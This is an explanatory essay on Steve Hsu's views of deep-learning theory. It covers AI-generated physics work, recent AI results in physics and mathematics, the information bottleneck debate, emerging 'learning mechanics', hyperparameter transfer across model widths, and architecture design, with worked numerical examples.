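The proposal resembles the Einstein example on a small scale, since it applies known mathematics to a question where it seems likely to fit. The formalism advances a quantum state through spacetime one small region at a time. If light can't travel between two regions, the order in which they are advanced shouldn't matter. GPT-5 suggested using this requirement to test whether a nonlinear theory is compatible with relativity. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri considered the underlying problem valid and unsolved.

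*Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) argues that the test doesn't do this. It accepts theories with local equations and rejects those without them, whether or not the theories are linear. For example, it accepts a nonlinear theory by Steven Weinberg that physicists had shown to conflict with relativity 35 years earlier. Their argument relied on entanglement, which GPT-5's test doesn't consider. If Alice and Bob share a suitable pair of entangled particles and Alice finds hers spinning up, the expected spin of Bob's changes at once from 0 to −1. In Weinberg's theory, that would instantly change the law governing Bob's particle, however far away he is.

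*Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) also rejects the paper's central claim, arguing that the nonlinear equation does satisfy the requirement. Oppenheim adds that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw until someone pointed them towards it. Hsu himself had warned that such models confabulate, and The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports his view that even experts can miss the models' mistakes. So a model did produce an idea by abstract similarity, but the similarity was misleading.

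### New problems in 2026

Those models are now a year old, and newer ones do far better on unpublished problems. The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 such problems, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) covers topics ranging from wormholes in string theory to the Hubbard model of interacting electrons. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models solved about 60 percent in preliminary September results, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90 percent. The final count was 49 out of 50, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), and Astra also exposed errors in several human solutions.

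Memorized answers can't explain those scores. But a new problem can still be close to the training data in Hsu's sense, and specialists chose these problems partly because known methods would solve them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is harder to explain for anyone who thinks networks only recombine nearby examples. The hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years before a mathematician and Anthropic's Claude proved it together, and a computer checked about 17 million lines of proof code.

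This doesn't refute Hsu's argument, because of the argument's condition. Mathematics is about as regular as a subject can be, because a valid inference is valid in every proof, including one unlike any the model has seen. A proof checker also changes the task by letting a system make many attempts and keep only what passes. The network therefore doesn't have to be right each time, whereas Domingos's theorem describes a single prediction from a trained model. The proofs are strong evidence against a cruder reading of Hsu, that a network can't go beyond its examples at all.

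Physics has no such checker for its deepest questions. Huxiu reports that AI has yet to make a physics discovery that physicists recognize as major. Researchers have used Astra to work out a new proposal for quantum gravity, but no experiment or machine can currently check whether it is right.

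## Whether theory lags practice

In January 2018, Hsu wrote a short post advertising a one-day workshop at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute that March. The complaint that theory had fallen behind came mostly from the organizers, whose announcement he copied. They wrote that experimental results had moved far faster than formal understanding. They thought this limited what scientists could do with networks in physics and biology, and kept engineers from designing the next generation of networks systematically. Hsu added only that he wanted a better theory, that the workshop looked interesting, and that he hoped the talks would go online.

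### Recipes and theorems

In a December 2024 interview with the podcast Information Theory, Hsu said that people in machine learning range from those who follow recipes or use other people's software packages to a very small group who prove theorems. When the interviewer mentioned a friend who complained that most practitioners don't understand their methods from first principles, Hsu agreed. He said that, similarly, most genomicists don't know that L1-penalized regression comes with performance guarantees, and that they don't really care when he explains this at conferences.

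The comparison with deep learning is imperfect because nobody has a theorem for large neural networks comparable to the L1 theorems. A genomicist who ignores the L1 theorems is ignoring results about the method they use, and so misses much more than someone who trains a large neural network by recipe.

Hsu also gives theory a smaller role than the 2018 post might suggest. In his Oxford lecture, released in May 2023 as Manifold's *Artificial Intelligence & Large Language Models*, he separated the questions that mathematicians, physicists and engineers ask about networks. He said the engineer's question, how to build useful models, is the one that really matters in the real world. He also retold a story from the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun. When researchers first tried backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight, it failed because of a bug in their code,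 but they blamed local minima. Hsu's point was that a wrong theoretical idea, carried over from low-dimensional problems, can hold up a field because people conclude that an approach is hopeless.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby's information bottleneck, the subject of Hsu's one-sentence post, is a good example of how hard it is to test an attractive theory of deep learning. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. In bits, it is

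I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. If the variables are independent, it is zero.

Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and the label Y is whether X is odd or even. Identifying X takes three yes-or-no answers, so X contains 3 bits of information, but only 1 bit is about the label. In 1999, Tishby and two collaborators proposed looking for the representation T of the input that minimizes

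I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term penalizes keeping information about the input, and β is the weight given to each bit about the label. With β = 2, copying X exactly gives 3 − 2 = 1, discarding everything gives 0, and keeping only whether X is odd or even gives 1 − 2 = −1, the minimum. If β is below 1, discarding everything is best.

Tishby later proposed that the layers of a deep network come to approximate such representations. Hsu describes the layers as a Markov chain, meaning each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it. As the University of Oxford's *Theories of DL Lecture 14 Information Bottleneck* explains, information about the label therefore can never increase from one layer to the next. At best, a layer keeps all the information about the label that it receives and discards everything else.

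Hsu also calls the compressed representation "coarse grained", a term from physics. To study a magnet, a physicist might replace every block of nine atoms with a single arrow pointing the way most of them point. If each atom can point up or down, this reduces the 512 possible arrangements of a block to two. Repeating the step removes more small-scale detail while keeping what determines the magnet's large-scale behaviour. This is the idea behind the renormalization group, one of the main tools of theoretical physics. A speaker at the Israel Physical Society reported analytical results that support an explicit link between the renormalization group and deep learning. However, the physicist keeps what matters at large distances, while Tishby's network keeps whatever predicts the label, which could be a tiny detail.

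### Do networks compress what they learn?

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the theory in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small networks with twelve yes-or-no inputs, which allow 4,096 combinations. The units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into.

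The AI researcher Lilian Weng (2017) describes Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots of 50 networks at the start of training, after 400 passes through the data and after 9,000. In the first phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In the second, much longer phase, they lost information about the input but kept information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought this compression came from the randomness in gradient descent when each step uses only some of the examples, and that it explained why networks generalize. In *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2018 physics meeting, Tishby called deep networks "provably optimal universal learning machines" for a certain class of problems.

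Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found the same two phases with tanh units, but the compression phase disappeared when they used rectified linear units, which replace negative totals with zero and are much more common in practice.

The difference comes from the bins. Suppose a tanh unit receives inputs of 0.5 and 1. With a weight of 1, its outputs are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins. If training raises the weight to 5, the outputs become 0.987 and 0.9999, which both fall into the top bin. The measured information drops, although the two outputs are still different numbers. With the same weight, a rectified linear unit would output 2.5 and 5, which are easy to tell apart.

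Saxe and colleagues also studied linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly. Some of these generalized well without compressing. The tanh networks still compressed when every training step used all the training examples, so compression didn't require the randomness that Tishby credited for it. Networks did discard information about parts of the input irrelevant to the task, but they did this while fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards.

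Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied in the paper's public review that its estimates of mutual information were poor, and that rectified linear networks also compress when measured properly. The disagreement was hard to settle because an ordinary network has no randomness once it is trained. Different inputs nearly always give slightly different outputs, so the true mutual information hardly changes, and the measured value depends on the choice of bins. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues addressed this by adding a little noise to each unit, which makes the mutual information meaningful. They found compression in some networks and traced it to inputs with the same label clustering together.

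The clustering has held up better than the theory that networks generalize because of a separate compression phase. In image classifiers, examples of each category end up packed tightly around their average in the last hidden layer, a pattern called neural collapse. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) include it among the regularities they think a theory should explain. They find the information-theoretic view insightful and expect something like it to prove right, but they point out that it doesn't yet explain how a network's design and training cause the compression.

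### The case for a theory in 2026

Simon and thirteen colleagues, including Arthur Jacot, a co-discoverer of the neural tangent kernel, argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging. It would predict overall quantities such as a network's average error, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They give five kinds of evidence: models that theorists can solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, an understanding of training settings, and similarities between very different networks.

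Deep linear networks, which Saxe had studied in 2014, are among the solvable models. The smallest one multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and b, so all that matters is their product u = ab. If the correct value is s, the weights start out equal, and the loss is half the squared error, then under gradient flow

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then levels off at s. Starting from u = 0.001, a strong pattern with s = 4 is half learned at about t = 1. A weak pattern with s = 1 is still below 1 percent then, and isn't half learned until about t = 3.5. Larger linear networks can also learn patterns one after another, starting with the strongest. This may explain why gradient descent finds simple functions first, although real networks are nonlinear and no single theory yet covers them.

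Theorists have found a limit in which even infinitely wide networks learn features. Hsu accepted in 2021 that infinitely wide networks miss important properties of real ones, which is true of the older neural tangent kernel limit. In the newer limit, the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width, so the earlier layers have to change more to produce the right output. The effect also appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the larger network's weights grew and lined up with those of the three units, but with a large multiplier they barely moved, even though the training error fell.

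One of the empirical laws is that when a typical neural network is trained on all its examples at every step, the largest curvature of the loss rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays there. In the earlier one-parameter model, gradient descent is unstable above that value. The loss (2w − 6)² has a curvature of 8, so the learning rate must be below 2/8 = 0.25. At 0.3, a weight that starts at 1 jumps to 5.8 and then to −0.92, getting further from the correct value of 3 each time. A neural network's weights also start to oscillate, but the oscillations push them towards flatter parts of the loss, which stops them from diverging. Theorists can now predict this behaviour quite accurately once it starts, but they can't yet fully explain why the curvature rises.

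Scaling laws have had far more influence on how companies build language models. A model's error, measured as its loss, falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In fits published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, making a model ten times larger lowered its loss by about 16 percent when data and computing power weren't limiting. Hsu linked to that paper in the notes for *AI Global Odyssey*, a 2024 episode of Manifold. According to an outside summary, he argued there that the transformer, the standard design for language models, would probably reach a limit, and that significant improvements were unlikely in the near future. Models have improved enormously since then. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponent in a scaling law from the data and the network's design, so researchers still have to measure it.

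Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also appear to represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, though this depends on how researchers measure similarity. If different designs keep producing the same result, the data probably explains most of it, which fits Hsu's 2021 argument.

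### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Theory has most clearly changed practice in how engineers choose the settings they must fix before training, such as the learning rate. By Hsu's estimate, a single training run for a leading language model already cost something like 10 million dollars in 2023, so nobody could afford to try many values at full size and keep the best.

Trying the values on a small model first doesn't work well with the usual setup, because the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n weighted inputs. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, but the changes from training are coordinated and add up. With the optimizers normally used for language models, each step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so it can change the total by about nη. If the width goes from 100 to 10,000,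 the same learning rate has a hundred times the effect.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to correct for this in 2021. They wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ,

and calculated the power c that each layer needs for its features to keep changing by a reasonable amount at any width. In the example above, c is −1. One can then find η₀ on a small model and use it on a large one. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It did better than the published model of that size, and the tuning cost only 7 percent as much as the training.

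The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well. It describes what happens as width goes to infinity, but real networks are narrow compared with the amount of data they learn from. The practical benefit depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width increases, which theorists can only partly explain. Still, the calculation came first, and engineers used it to train models more cheaply.

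### Experiment still leads design

Such cases are rare. Simon and colleagues concede that researchers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. The transformer is an example. It uses matrices called queries and keys to calculate which words in a passage are relevant to each other. When a physicist at Oxford pressed Hsu on what these matrices do to the words, Hsu tried an example, doubted it, and admitted that their effect was a mystery to him too.

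He did guess, based on his work on sparsity in genomics, that the model would work almost as well with the smallest numbers in these matrices set to zero. Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh had just tested something close to this in *SparseGPT* (2023), on most of the weights of a language model with 175 billion parameters. They could delete only about the smallest 10 percent of those weights without hurting accuracy, and deleting more than 30 percent ruined the model. But when they chose the weights more carefully and adjusted the rest to compensate, they could delete at least half with little loss of accuracy. Hsu was right that many of the numbers are dispensable, but size alone is not a reliable way to choose them.

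By summer 2026, Hsu was describing recent progress in mathematics and physics as somewhat "brute force-ish". He believes it comes mostly from further training on worked solutions, which laboratories pay human experts to write. He also thinks current network designs are far less efficient than they could be, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred. His example of an improvement is a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which side channels carry information past several layers at once. An earlier version of these channels could become unstable because small increases multiply from layer to layer. A signal that grows by 10 percent at each of 100 layers ends up almost 14,000 times larger. DeepSeek prevented this growth by making the mixing weights nonnegative, with every row and column adding up to 1. The mathematics was old and simple, and it helped because experiments had already produced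 a promising design with a specific fault.

So the organizers' complaint about systematic design is still largely valid. Engineers can use theory to adjust the learning rate for a wider network, and increasingly for a deeper one, but not to choose which kind of network to build. The organizers' other complaint is much weaker now, since most of the researchers Hsu knows use AI models every day and check the output instead of waiting for a theory. Hsu himself wanted a better explanation of why deep learning works so well, and researchers have found one mainly for simplified networks and for a few measurable features of real ones.

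Hsu now expects AI models to take over part of the search for better designs, possibly a significant part within a year or two. A model would propose a change to its own architecture, test it on a network of perhaps eight billion parameters, and keep it if the results improved. He thinks this resembles research in mathematics and physics, which is one reason he closely follows the models' progress in those fields. But a model could find a better design this way even if neither it nor any person could explain why the design works.
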